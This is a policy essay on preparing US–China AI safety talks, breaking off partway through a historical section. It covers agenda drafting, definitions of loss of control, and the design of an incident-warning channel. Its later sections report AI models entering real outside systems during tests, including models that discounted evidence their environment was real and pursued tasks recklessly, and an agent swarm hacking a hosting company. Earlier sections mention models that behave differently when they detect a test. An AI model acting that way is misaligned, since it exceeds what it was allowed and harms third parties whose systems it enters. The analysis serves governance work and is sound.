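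Sheehan's account of influence on a Chinese institution is more convincing than the stories about agendas because it describes each step from an unofficial conversation to a government decision. In 2024 the United States was organizing an international network of government AI safety institutes, and foreign contacts told Chinese experts that China would need its own institute even to be considered for an invitation. Some of those experts then pressed their government to create one. After months of debate, it approved the association that Yao and others launched in Paris in February 2025. The association is weaker than a real institute, and China was not among the network's founding members. The account also depends on what people told Sheehan privately.

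Officials could make the next case easier to judge, and probably more useful, by making a specific request. Before a session on biological misuse, for example, the two heads of delegation could jointly ask the Brookings–Tsinghua group for a two-page list of the terms its members agree on and the terms they don't. They would set a deadline a month before the meeting and name the official on each side who will read the list. If some of its wording then appears in the agenda, the source will be clear.

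## Drafting the agenda: scope, order and shared definitions

The officials who draft the agenda have to agree on what each item covers and leaves out. If the next agenda listed only "AI safety", one delegation could prepare to compare tests and the other to complain about chips, and both would be on topic. The officials also have to choose the order of the items and find out whether the main terms mean the same thing in both capitals.

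### From a private position to a public statement

Diplomats usually work out an agenda through a series of papers, each slightly more official than the last. For a first technical session, the two governments could do this in six steps over about two months, while they choose their delegations.

1. Each government settles its own position. Its agencies write down what they want to learn, what they can disclose and what they will refuse to discuss.
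2. One government sends the other a "non-paper", an informal text without a letterhead, a signature or a named author. The other side can criticize it without making an official reply, and the sender can drop an idea without appearing to retreat.
3. Both governments send lists of proposed items on the same day, so that neither writes its list as an answer to the other's. Officials keep the items that appear on both lists, bargain over the rest, and refer some of them to another channel.
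4. One side drafts an annotated agenda, with a few lines under each heading on what the item covers, what it excludes, who will speak and for how long. The other side corrects it. The drafter has some influence over the wording, so the two could take turns from one meeting to the next.
5. They turn each heading into one or two questions for the experts to answer.
6. They exchange drafts of what each will say publicly afterwards.

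The first step is the easiest to skip, because the other side cannot see whether a government has done it. It is also the step where a government can get outside help. Kimmel notes that after the May summit, the US government asked for public comments on the new Board of Trade, and suggests that it do the same for the AI talks.

In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, recommends starting with "selective sharing" instead of negotiating detailed rules on what each side must disclose. The two sides would exchange limited information about worrying incidents, and could begin with cases that are already public. Starting with public cases would save a lot of time in step one, since agencies would have less to clear. The delegations would still need to know which follow-up questions they are not allowed to answer.

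At the same Brookings event, Sheehan suggested comparing how each country evaluates the risk of losing control of a model, including models that behave differently when they detect a test. An annotated agenda item on this subject might look like this invented example.

| Part of the item | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Heading | Testing AI agents for loss of control |
| Questions | How can testers tell that a model is behaving well only because it has recognized the test? What makes a sandbox, a closed environment for testing, hard to escape? |
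| Covers | Published incidents, ways of supervising a test, and how testers report a failure |
| Leaves out | Models' scores, prompts that work on a particular model, chips and computing power, and military systems |
| Papers | Two pages from each side, one week before the meeting |
| Result | A list of practices that both sides already follow, with no new commitments |

If the agenda gives only a heading, a delegate can read out a prepared speech. Doing that in answer to the second question is harder, and an expert on the other side would notice. The line on what the item leaves out protects both delegations, because an engineer who declines to discuss a model's scores can point to the agenda rather than seem evasive.

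Drafting the public statements before the meeting can expose a disagreement about its purpose. Suppose Washington drafts a statement that the experts discussed keeping powerful models away from terrorists, while Beijing drafts one that they discussed fair access to AI. The two governments would have found the problem weeks early. They could agree on one factual paragraph giving the subjects discussed, any understanding reached and the date of the next meeting, and each could add its own comments below, so they would not need a joint statement. One agreed sentence from Shenzhen about military AI would have made it unnecessary to compare Bessent's three versions of what the presidents said.

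### Which item comes first

Economists have studied the order of an agenda mainly in negotiations, where each item ends in a settlement. In the 1990 article *The Importance of the Agenda in Bargaining*, Chaim Fershtman analyzed two parties who value several issues differently and settle them one at a time. Each party prefers to start with the issue that matters least to itself and most to the other.

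A hypothetical case illustrates one reason why. Suppose the United States and China are negotiating the terms of an incident channel and a testing agreement. The channel is worth up to 1 point to the United States and up to 3 to China, while the testing agreement is worth up to 3 to the United States and up to 1 to China. A side gets an item's full value if they settle it on that side's terms, and half if they split the difference. Neither item takes effect until they have settled both.

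Suppose the two sides split the first item evenly and settle the second by the Nash solution, a standard rule of bargaining theory that picks the terms that maximize the product of the two sides' totals. If the channel comes first, the United States gets 0.5 from it and China gets 1.5. Settling the testing agreement entirely on American terms then brings the totals to 3.5 and 1.5, with a product of 5.25. Splitting it evenly would give each side a total of 2, with a product of only 4, so the agreement is settled on American terms. China could hold out, but it would be risking the 1.5 it has already secured for a gain of at most 1.

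| Order | Total for the United States | Total for China |
|---|---|---|
| Channel first, then testing | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Testing first, then channel | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Both together | 3 | 3 |

Negotiators who looked ahead would fight harder over the first item than they do in this example. But both sides would still find the last row attractive, because negotiating the two items together lets each give way on the item it cares less about, which raises the combined total from 5 to 6. The United States would do slightly better, with 3.5, if it chose the order itself, but it could expect only 2.5 if a coin toss decided the order.

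Later models let the parties choose which issues to negotiate together. Roman Inderst (2000), in *Multi-Issue Bargaining with Endogenous Agenda*, found that they negotiate over everything at once if all the projects benefit both of them. If some projects help one side and hurt the other, the agenda can greatly change the outcome, and there may be long delays. In *Bargaining Piecemeal or All at Once?* (2001), Kevin Lang and Robert Rosenthal let each negotiator make an offer on any number of the open issues. They identified conditions under which offers covering all of them prevail, though these conditions do not always hold. Relief from chip export controls is close to the kind of project that helps one side and hurts the other, so neither result supports adding chips to a safety agenda.

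Most of this reasoning does not apply to a dialogue. The experts settle nothing, so a delegation's gains on the first item cannot make it more eager to give way on the second. There is also no fixed value to divide, and each side may have to discuss an item to learn how much it matters to them. The models also assume that the parties reach every item, but a one-day meeting with interpreters may run out of time.

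The order of items in a dialogue affects how much time each gets and what each side discloses before hearing from the other. The subject that both sides most want to discuss should come before lunch. The delegations should take turns speaking first, because if the Americans always did, they would reveal a good deal before knowing how much the Chinese will say. China's statement on export controls fits best in the opening remarks, with a time limit, where it cannot interrupt a technical discussion. The bargaining models are more useful for the incident channel, which, unlike the dialogue, involves mutual obligations. Officials should negotiate the channel's main terms as a package.

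### Safety, security, control and misuse

The common Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". English-speaking specialists usually use "safety" for accidents and harmful behavior by a model, and "security" for protection against attackers. A Chinese official who proposes an item on AI *anquan* may mean either, and may also mean preventing a chatbot from producing content that the Communist Party bans. The English word "safety" also has a political history. Early in Trump's second term, Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety", and the administration removed the word from the name of the government's model-testing institute.

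*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares policy documents that show the two countries classifying dangerous abilities differently. A test by a Chinese state-linked think tank placed hazardous chemicals under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. Biden's executive order on AI focused on how much a model would help someone make a weapon, beyond what was already on the internet. A model that repeats a textbook's account of a poison could fail the Chinese test but cause little concern under the American order. Siddiqui and colleagues collected their documents in April 2024, and Chinese testing has since moved closer to the American approach. Even so, two experts comparing "pass rates for chemical risk" should first check that their tests measure the same thing.

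"Controllable" is harder to define. American experts in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue define controllability as the ability to understand, regulate and manage a system's decisions and output. In Chinese cybersecurity policy, "secure and controllable" technology has often meant technology that foreign suppliers cannot tamper with or cut off. An American model could meet the first standard and fail the second. For example, Anthropic switched off two models in June 2026 to comply with a Commerce Department order. The models were controllable in the American sense, but foreign customers could not prevent the shutdown.

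Officials also disagree about whose actions count as "misuse". Bessent has talked about criminals and terrorists, while the American delegation in Geneva complained of misuse by China itself. During the state visit, Xi called for joint efforts to prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI, which could have either meaning. It is safer for an agenda to name the act, such as a private person using a model to get help with a pathogen. That wording would leave out government surveillance, so an American delegation that wanted to discuss it would have to propose it openly.

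### Two glossaries

The most sustained work on these differences is unofficial. According to Brookings (2025), participants in its dialogue with Tsinghua noticed early on that the lack of shared definitions kept them from understanding each other's views precisely. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reports that they began at a meeting in Munich in February 2024 by comparing definitions of six military terms that government agencies in each country had already published. They did not try to merge the definitions, because the result would have been the lowest common denominator.

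The project's two teams wrote parallel glossaries. The American team published its first version in August 2024, then added nine terms in March 2025 and one more in January 2026. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025), the two sides proposed 20 terms about AI risk for the second round, and each then wrote its own definitions of nine. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua participant, told China Daily that the purpose was "understanding why we define things differently."

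The entries below come from Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) and, on the Chinese side, Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) and *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025).

| Term | American experts | Chinese experts |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | Once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human action. | Some are acceptable. An "unacceptable" one is lethal, acts without any human control, cannot be stopped, kills indiscriminately, and learns beyond human prediction. |
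| Meaningful human control | Operators make informed decisions with enough information, using a well-designed weapon and proper training. | Not an official military term. Humans confirm critical steps, such as verifying the target and launching the strike. |
| Transparency | How much information about a system is available to people. | People can clearly understand the system, but transparency must not harm national interests. |
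| Loss of control | Humans are unable to direct or oversee a system. | A system does not run according to set rules or human wishes, or humans lose the ability to manage it. |

A drone that chooses its own targets but that an officer can call back is an autonomous weapon under the American definition, but it is not "unacceptable" under the Chinese one, which requires all five features. A ban based on the Chinese definition would cover almost no weapons that armies want, because commanders have little use for a weapon that attacks at random and cannot be stopped. However, the Chinese reading of meaningful human control is stricter than the American one in one respect, because it requires a person to confirm the strike itself.

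The entries on loss of control would matter in a real incident. Suppose an AI agent breaks out of a test and enters another company's network, and engineers shut it down within an hour. The agent did not follow its rules, so it meets the first half of the Chinese definition. It is less clear whether it meets the American definition, because the engineers could still stop it. The problem goes beyond translation. The Tsinghua experts found no established definition of the term as applied to AI in Chinese writing, and Müller and Snell (2026) found that even works that discuss loss of control at length do not first establish what control is. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, treat loss of control as a matter of degree, which may be more useful for officials than a yes-or-no definition.

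A definition that looks neutral can also treat the two countries differently. The American glossary calls a risk catastrophic if the event would permanently harm at least 20 percent of a nation's population, or make half its infrastructure or livable environment unusable. Both governments would call smaller events catastrophes, but under the population test a disaster would have to permanently harm about 68 million people in the United States and about 280 million in China.

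The United States and the European Union chose a joint list of AI terms. *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*, published by NIST, the US standards agency, says that officials received 34 contributions when they asked for outside comments on the first edition. The second edition, in April 2024, added 13 terms and updated 24, according to Nextgov's *US, EU update shared AI taxonomy, unveil new research alliance* (2024). This work is useful for allies who hope to write compatible rules. Washington and Beijing would spend months on a joint list and gain little from it in a dialogue. Parallel definitions are enough for discussing loss of control. A duty to report something requires shared definitions, but only of the few terms on which the duty depends.

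### When a vague word helps

In September 2026 the two governments could not agree on a name for the technology, but this did almost no harm. The White House wrote of "SI incidents", with SI short for super intelligence, according to IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote of "AI incidents". Trump has argued that "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake". When reporters asked Beijing about the new name, a spokesperson said that China respected the American choice and that the parties could seek consensus as the technology developed, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). The Chinese text of the answer uses the word *tifa*, meaning a set political phrase, which treats the name as a matter of American political language.

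Using two names was skillful because it let each president keep the word he wanted without requiring any official to do anything differently. But researchers normally use "superintelligence" (SI) for systems far more capable than people. If an ordinary model disrupted a power grid, an American official who wanted to avoid an awkward call could say that it was not an "SI incident". A sentence in the channel's procedures stating that the two names refer to the same systems would prevent this.

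A drafter can test any vague word in the same way, by asking whether an official would have to act differently depending on its meaning. The ambiguity does no harm for now if the answer is no, but otherwise the two governments have only postponed the dispute, probably to a worse moment. "Strategic stability", the phrase they chose for their whole relationship, is a mixed case. It requires nothing specific of either government, yet Beijing could still accuse Washington of violating it after an arms sale to Taiwan. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) called the phrase "a mutually useful ambiguity", because after the May summit Washington could advertise deals and Beijing could advertise a doctrine.

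Xi and Obama's 2015 agreement on hacking shows how such a postponement can end. Each government promised only not to "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets to give companies a competitive advantage, so spying for national security was still allowed. The Obama administration had been preparing sanctions over Chinese hacking, so both leaders had a reason to accept wording that avoided a confrontation during Xi's visit.

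But if hackers copy the plans for a jet engine, an investigator can find out which files left the network, and sometimes who took them. To tell whether the thief wanted to help an air force or an aircraft manufacturer, the investigator would need to know what happens to the plans inside China, and the same plans could help both. Neither government trusted the other to judge the thief's purpose.

The promise may have had some effect. In 2016 the security company FireEye reported a steep fall in intrusions by groups based in China. However, the decline had begun in 2014, before the agreement, and by 2018 American officials were publicly accusing China of breaking it. At the same summit, the two governments also agreed to respond promptly to each other's requests for information about malicious hacking. That promise was more modest and much easier to judge, because each side could count its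 requests and the replies. In an AI text, words such as "knowingly", "malicious" and "for military advantage" would make compliance hard to judge, as in 2015, while a promise to answer a written question within a set number of days would avoid that problem.

### Agreeing to start without settling the end

When the two sides disagree about what kind of agreement to aim for, a mandate can leave that open. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at UN meetings in Geneva since 2014. Many want a treaty, while the United States and Russia have resisted binding rules. In 2023 the governments nevertheless told a group of experts to work on elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be legally binding.

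This wording lets governments that want a treaty start drafting, and governments that oppose one take part without agreeing to one. But it only postpones the argument about legal force. Meanwhile, every delegation has to read each sentence as if it might become law, which encourages vague drafting.

Leaving the legal force open still seems reasonable here, because the definition may matter more. A binding ban that covered only weapons with all five features in China's definition would restrict armies less than a voluntary code based on the American definition. Governments can judge how much they mind being bound once they know what the rules cover.

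A working group under the US–China AI dialogue could use the same method on a smaller scale. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said at the Brookings event that arms control was the wrong framework for AI at this stage, and that standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic. Others hope for binding limits one day. The group can compare testing methods before this disagreement is resolved. Its mandate needs to specify the subject, the members, the deadline, the document it must produce and the officials who will receive it. It should also cover what happens if the governments never decide on the document's status. The simplest option is to keep it as a working paper that either country can use.

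This method is less suitable for a duty to warn, because an official who learns of a serious incident in the middle of the night has to know whether the agreement requires a call or only permits one.

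## Preparing one item in full: a channel for AI incidents

Each government has described the incident channel in a single sentence that commits it only to setting the channel up. Most of the other public detail comes from Scott Bessent. His New York proposal of 20 September covered incidents serious enough to count as national security events. He presented it as a way to communicate rather than a treaty, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). In his 10 November speech, he said each country could use the channel to warn of serious incidents involving its own models, as summarized in Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026).

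Bessent's September version depends on how much harm an incident could do, and the November version also depends on whose model it is. A 2024 article in Lawfare imagined China learning that an AI system from a third country was accumulating money on global stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. China would want to call Washington within minutes, but the model would not be Chinese.

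| What officials have to settle | Made public | Unstated in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an incident | Bessent's two descriptions. Beijing's text has only "AI incidents". | A definition, and whether military systems count |
| Threshold for a warning | Bessent's word "serious" | Any measure of harm, and whether a warning is a duty |
| Sender and receiver | Nothing except that the channel is bilateral | The offices, their hours and their languages |
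| Authentication | Nothing | How a receiver knows that a message is genuine |
| Contents | Nothing | What a warning must include and may leave out |
| Use by the receiver | Nothing | Who may see a warning, and for what purpose |
| Testing | Nothing | How often, and who takes part |

Governments rarely publish how they authenticate messages, so officials may have made more progress in private. But companies will need to know what to report and to whom. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) cites Christopher LaRoche, who argues that without shared criteria for a warning, one side could misread a technical failure as an attack. Asia Society warns that unless agencies can define thresholds and authorize a follow-up, the leaders' endorsement "produces a channel rather than a process."

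### A line that worked and a call that nobody took

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Washington needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Nikita Khrushchev. The following June, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, which opened on 30 August 1963. Each leader wrote in his own language and the receiving side translated, which gave both time to think. The agreement required each government to keep its end working and to deliver messages promptly to its leader, but it did not require a reply.

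In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship. President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American planes were flying towards the ship to help it. Otherwise Soviet commanders in the Mediterranean might have thought that the United States was joining the war. An AI channel would likewise be used to explain something that the other side can see but may misunderstand.

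The Defense Telephone Link between Washington and Beijing has a worse record. On 4 February 2023, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak with his Chinese counterpart. The Chinese military did not connect the call. China's defense ministry later said that Washington had not created the proper atmosphere for a conversation, so the problem was not technical. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* suggests that an AI hotline could go unused in the same way.

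The link is slow even in calm periods. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh report in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that either side must give 48 hours' notice to set up a call. They add that calls on a separate Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after the Belgrade bombing in 1999 and the Hainan collision in 2001.

Moscow and Washington set up their hotline just after they had badly frightened each other, and no channel design can create that motive. But the form of contact also affects whether a channel gets used. In 2023, a Chinese minister would have had to talk to his American counterpart, whose forces had just shot down the balloon, and declining was a way to protest. A written notice arrives even if nobody wants to talk, and a duty officer can acknowledge it without asking a minister. Beijing could still choose not to reply, but it would have the information.

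Another precedent is the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which Washington set up under a 1987 agreement with Moscow and keeps open around the clock. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, considers it a possible model if Washington and Beijing avoid its limitations. The center's staff have exchanged standard forms about missiles with their Russian counterparts for decades, so they get regular practice. In 2013 the two countries agreed to use their centers for cyber incidents as well. Three years later the Obama administration used that link, which was meant for clearing up accidents, to send Moscow a warning about Russian interference in the American election. Elmgren and Koh would keep such accusations out of the AI channel by handling clearly hostile acts by a state elsewhere.

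### What counts, and when a warning is due

Elmgren and Koh define an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behavior endangers life or property and requires "an urgent large-scale response". This excludes slow problems, such as a model whose performance gradually gets worse. The definition is sensible for emergencies, but an official would have to judge how large a response is needed before anyone knows what has happened.

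An unsigned memo, *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, would have each government report within 48 hours if an AI system killed or seriously harmed more than one person, caused losses of more than $200,000, or seriously breached or disrupted critical infrastructure for over an hour. The loss threshold is far too low for a channel between two great powers, since a pricing error by one retailer's software could exceed it. The criteria might also miss a model that escaped supervision but did no damage, which the other government would very much want to know about.

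Danger to the other country is a better guide than damage already done. Officials could separate two kinds of message:

- An *alert*, sent at once, for an incident that is still going on and could reach the other country or look like an attack on it.
- A *notice*, sent within three days of discovery, for a contained incident in which an AI system entered or damaged someone else's systems without its operators' approval.

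The alert could be mandatory while the notice stays voluntary. Elmgren and Koh would make everything voluntary, which is easier to agree on and avoids disputes over compliance. But then nobody can tell whether a silent government had nothing to report or chose not to report. A duty limited to alerts would rarely apply, and the receiving government would often see the incident for itself, so it could sometimes tell whether the sender had met the duty.

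Either version would leave most AI failures to the ordinary dialogue. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes continuously sharing safety knowledge from formally notifying others of a particular event. Experts can discuss patterns and lessons at their regular meetings without using an emergency line.

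### Who sends a warning, and how the receiver knows it is genuine

Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department, which already runs the nuclear center, host the American side with support from the model testers at CAISI. The Chinese hosts would be the Foreign Ministry and the internet regulator, the CAC. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian hosts, but a civilian office may know nothing about a military system. In Lawfare's other example, a drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the US military wants to tell the Chinese military that the drone's behavior is unintended. Godek and Elmgren would adapt the existing defense channels for cases like this. The civilian office would then need a direct line to its own defense ministry, because at first nobody may know whether a faulty system is military.

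A company is usually the first to know of an incident. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, says the private sector is missing from the American proposal. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* describes a California law that requires developers to report critical safety incidents and a New York law that gives them about 72 hours to do so. These reports go to state authorities, so a developer could obey New York's law and still leave Washington unaware of an incident a day after the memo's 48-hour deadline for telling Beijing.

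Neither deadline would help in the worst cases. An AI system that interfered with a nuclear command network could leave either government only minutes to decide what the other had done (Baptista and Chen, 2026, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*). Each government needs a telephone number that its developers can call at any hour, and a duty officer allowed to send a first alert before all the facts are known.

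The receiver must also be able to rule out a forgery, which matters more now that software can imitate a minister's voice. Under the 1963 agreement, each government gave the other reels of random key tape for decoding its messages. Nobody can break such a code if the key is random, secret and never reused, and neither country had to reveal anything about its own ciphers. The AI channel could use the same method, but someone who guesses the text of a message can alter it on the way without the key. Each message therefore also needs a check code, which the sender calculates from the text and a second secret key.

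Authentication proves who sent a message but not that it is true. A government that had launched a cyberattack could blame a runaway model and ask for patience. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) treats the channel as a voluntary confidence-building measure and notes that the agreement has no means of verification or enforcement. The receiver should keep defending itself whatever the message says. It can trust a warning somewhat more if the warning explains how to block the activity, because an attacker who sent those instructions would undermine its own attack.

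### What a message contains and who may use it

The unsigned memo would include a summary of the failure and its effects, whether the developer has contained it, what will happen next, and a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model. For a released model the card is usually public. For an unreleased one it could tell a rival a great deal, and a receiver who is trying to protect a hospital network does not need it. A first alert could be limited to five things:

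1. When the incident began and whether it is continuing.
2. Which networks or places in the receiving country it may affect.
3. Whether the sending government ordered the activity.
4. What the receiver can do to block it.
5. What the sender does not yet know, and when it will write again.

The rules on how the receiver may use a warning will largely determine how often governments send one. Suppose that sending a warning harms the sender by C, through embarrassment and lost secrets, and benefits it by B if the other side would otherwise have misread the incident. If the probability of a misreading is p, sending the warning is worthwhile when p × B is greater than C. With invented values of 50 for B and 1 for C, a government would warn whenever p was above 2 percent. If it expected the receiver to use the warning to justify new export controls, C might rise to 10, and it would warn only when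 p was above 20 percent. Restricting what the receiver may do with a warning therefore affects the real threshold for sending one as much as the definition of an incident does.

A reasonable rule would let the receiver use a warning to protect people and systems, including by telling the companies that run those systems, but would not let the receiver publish it without the sender's consent. Any promise not to share material from the safety talks with the officials who write export controls should also cover warnings. The memo also recommends that reports be confidential and non-punitive. A written rule would at least give officials a reason to object if a warning turned up in a draft regulation.

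### Testing the line

Operators tested the Washington–Moscow line every hour. On average, a fault goes unnoticed for half the time between regular tests, which is 30 minutes with hourly tests and about two weeks with monthly ones. An AI channel therefore needs frequent automatic checks too.

These checks would not have revealed the problem of 2023, when the equipment worked and China declined the call. Elmgren and Koh recommend keeping the channel "warm" with regular exchanges outside emergencies. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) similarly urges the two governments to develop a habit of talking. The most informative test would be an unannounced drill at night or on a holiday. Officials could measure how long the other side takes to acknowledge a message, and then how long it takes to find someone who understands it. A long delay at the second step would show that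 the duty officers can't reach the experts quickly.

### The model intrusions of 2026 as a test

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

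| Threshold | Would it have required a warning to Beijing? |
|---|---|
| Damage (the unsigned memo) | Probably not for injuries. Possibly for losses, if the cost of investigating and repairing the systems counts. |
| Urgent large-scale response (Elmgren and Koh) | Probably not |
| National security event (Bessent, September) | Unclear. It would depend on whose systems the models entered. |
| Serious incident involving a country's own models (Bessent, November) | Yes, if entering an outside company's systems is serious |
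| Alert and notice, as proposed above | A voluntary notice would fit all four. An alert would be due only if a model was still active and could reach Chinese systems or look like an attack on China. |

The damage test performs worst. Four intrusions by models acting without permission might not have exceeded any of the memo's limits, even though another government could mistake such intrusions for an American intelligence operation.

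A notice sent shortly before Anthropic published would have revealed only what Beijing could soon read for itself. An alert sent during an intrusion would have revealed more: that an American developer was testing a model's hacking skills, that the model could get into real systems, and that its supervisors had not kept it contained. But the loss of secrecy would have been modest, since Anthropic had advertised in April what Mythos could do. It could be considerable for a model that nobody outside the company had heard of.

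Under identical reporting rules, a Chinese developer's notice would probably reveal more new information than an American developer's, at least until Chinese companies publish more. American Security Project's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025) reviewed thirty companies and found that 60 percent of the American ones, but none of the Chinese ones, published detailed information on novel risks from their products.

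If a Chinese laboratory had caused the four intrusions and Beijing had reported them, the US Commerce Department could have blacklisted the laboratory. American agencies could also use a report of unexpected abilities in a Chinese model as evidence in another dispute. On 8 September, according to Lim and Kok, three of them accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy the output of American models, and China called the charge groundless. Leaving the laboratory's name out of a report would not hide its identity for long, because few Chinese companies could have built such a model.

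Washington would have less to fear from chip rules because it sets them, but its warnings could also affect trade. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that two Chinese ministries have proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's export control list, partly because of the risk that AI could escape control. Beijing could cite an American warning to support such rules, or as a reason to keep American models out of Chinese companies. On balance, the American government could have sent a notice about Anthropic's incidents at little risk to itself, while a Chinese government in the same position would probably have kept quiet unless it trusted the limits on how its notice could be used.

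Another difficulty is working out which governments need to hear about an incident, as two cases involving OpenAI show. In June one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during an internal exercise, EconoTimes reports. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone's individual records had been accessed. A channel between Washington and Beijing would have been no use to Australia, the country that most needed to know. In July a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open models from developers around the world. Chinese companies publish their models there, so Beijing would have had good reason to ask whether anyone had tampered with them.

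These cases are now public, so the two governments could use them for a first exercise without either having to disclose a new failure. Each could write the alert it would have sent based on the facts known on the first day of the Hugging Face incident, then exchange drafts with the other. The drafts would show where the officials disagree about what to include.

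## What a poorly prepared first meeting does to later technical work

Poor drafts from such an exercise would do little harm. Many people worry much more that a bad first full meeting of delegations might set back technical cooperation for years, but the order of events in their usual example doesn't alone show that the meeting did the harm. In Geneva in 2024, one unproductive day preceded more than two years without official talks on AI, and MacCarthy and Schonander warn that "this mismatch could happen again." Governments that don't much want an agreement tend to prepare badly and also to let talks lapse, so the same reluctance could have caused both the bad meeting and the long gap.

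### How the harm might happen

A delegation that comes to compare safety tests and instead hears a speech about trade may conclude that the other side never meant to discuss testing. The cause could be a vague invitation, but the delegation would have trouble telling a misunderstanding from a deliberate switch of topic. If a meeting does this kind of damage, we would expect officials to still cite it years later as proof of bad faith.

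Experts also depend on senior people to release them from other work, clear their papers and defend them against critics at home. A minister has less reason to do this after a meeting that produced no visible results. The next technical team would then be smaller or more junior, or there would not be one.

A failed first meeting can also harden public positions. Each government publicly explains what it refused and why, and an offer that a leader has denounced on television is difficult to accept six months later.

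The last danger can come from a meeting that seems to go well. Experts agree on an early estimate, and leaders base a policy on it. When better data arrive, correcting the estimate looks like one government going back on its word, even though such corrections are routine in a laboratory.

All of this could make another meeting less likely. *Prenegotiation Development of Optimism in Intractable Conflict* (Pruitt, 2015) argues that parties to intractable conflicts usually negotiate only if they want to end the conflict and are optimistic that talks can succeed, unless outsiders put them under heavy pressure to settle. A bad first meeting would reduce optimism, and no outsider can push Washington and Beijing to resume talks.

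### Studying the issues or planning a strategy

Druckman's *Prenegotiation experience* (2023), a reprint of a 1968 article, describes an experiment on how negotiators prepare. Participants played union or company representatives in a simulated labor negotiation. Some prepared formal positions with their own team, while others talked through the issues freely with teammates or studied them with a member of the opposing team.

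The dispute was easier to resolve after either kind of study than after planning a strategy. In one comparison, nobody studied with the person they would later face, so the benefit could not have come from having met the opponent. This suggests that each government in the AI talks can gain a good deal by having its experts study a problem at home, and that unofficial experts from the two countries can usefully study it together even if none of them joins a delegation.

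Druckman (1993), in *Determinants of Compromising Behavior in Negotiation*, pooled 25 years of bargaining experiments and compared eight influences on how far people moved from their opening positions. Whether people prepared by studying the issues or by planning a strategy, and whether their general attitude was cooperative or competitive, had the largest average effects, each with a correlation of 0.39. For preparation, that is roughly what one would see if two-thirds of the people who studied the issues, but only a third of those who planned a strategy, moved further than the typical participant.

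The individual results varied widely. Both comparisons from the 1968 experiment gave 0.48, but a 1966 study by Bernard Bass gave 0.17 and Druckman's 1967 study only 0.03. Druckman thought the 1967 instructions had been too vague. Bass suspected that some of the groups told to study were planning strategy anyway. He had also used nine issues instead of four and set no deadline. If those differences explain his lower result, preparation matters most when there are few issues and little time, as there would be at a one-day meeting on AI.

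*Dogmatism, prenegotiation experience, and simulated group representation* (1967) found that studying with the other side had a weak effect on compromise, but that people who had done so agreed more about which issues were important. The second result is useful for drafting an agenda.

Druckman's *The Situational Levers of Negotiating Flexibility* describes an experiment in which scientists and diplomats played delegates at a conference on industrial emissions. Some worked under conditions meant to encourage compromise, including an instruction to study the issues, and others under conditions meant to prevent it. The combined effect was large, at 0.59, but several conditions changed at once, so the effect of preparation can't be isolated. Participants rated preparation among the stronger influences.

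These experiments are good evidence for studying the issues first. But they provide almost no evidence on whether a bad first meeting harms a second, because a typical session ended within two hours and the participants went home. They also measured willingness to compromise, whereas delegates to a dialogue don't have to concede anything. The only evidence on longer-term effects comes from historical cases.

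### The surprise attack conference

On 10 November 1958, five NATO countries and five Warsaw Pact countries met in Geneva to discuss how to prevent a surprise attack. The Americans had come for a technical discussion of inspection and observation, but the chief Soviet delegate, Vasily Kuznetsov, a first deputy foreign minister, said that reliable safeguards would require a complete ban on nuclear weapons, the closure of foreign bases and cuts in conventional forces.

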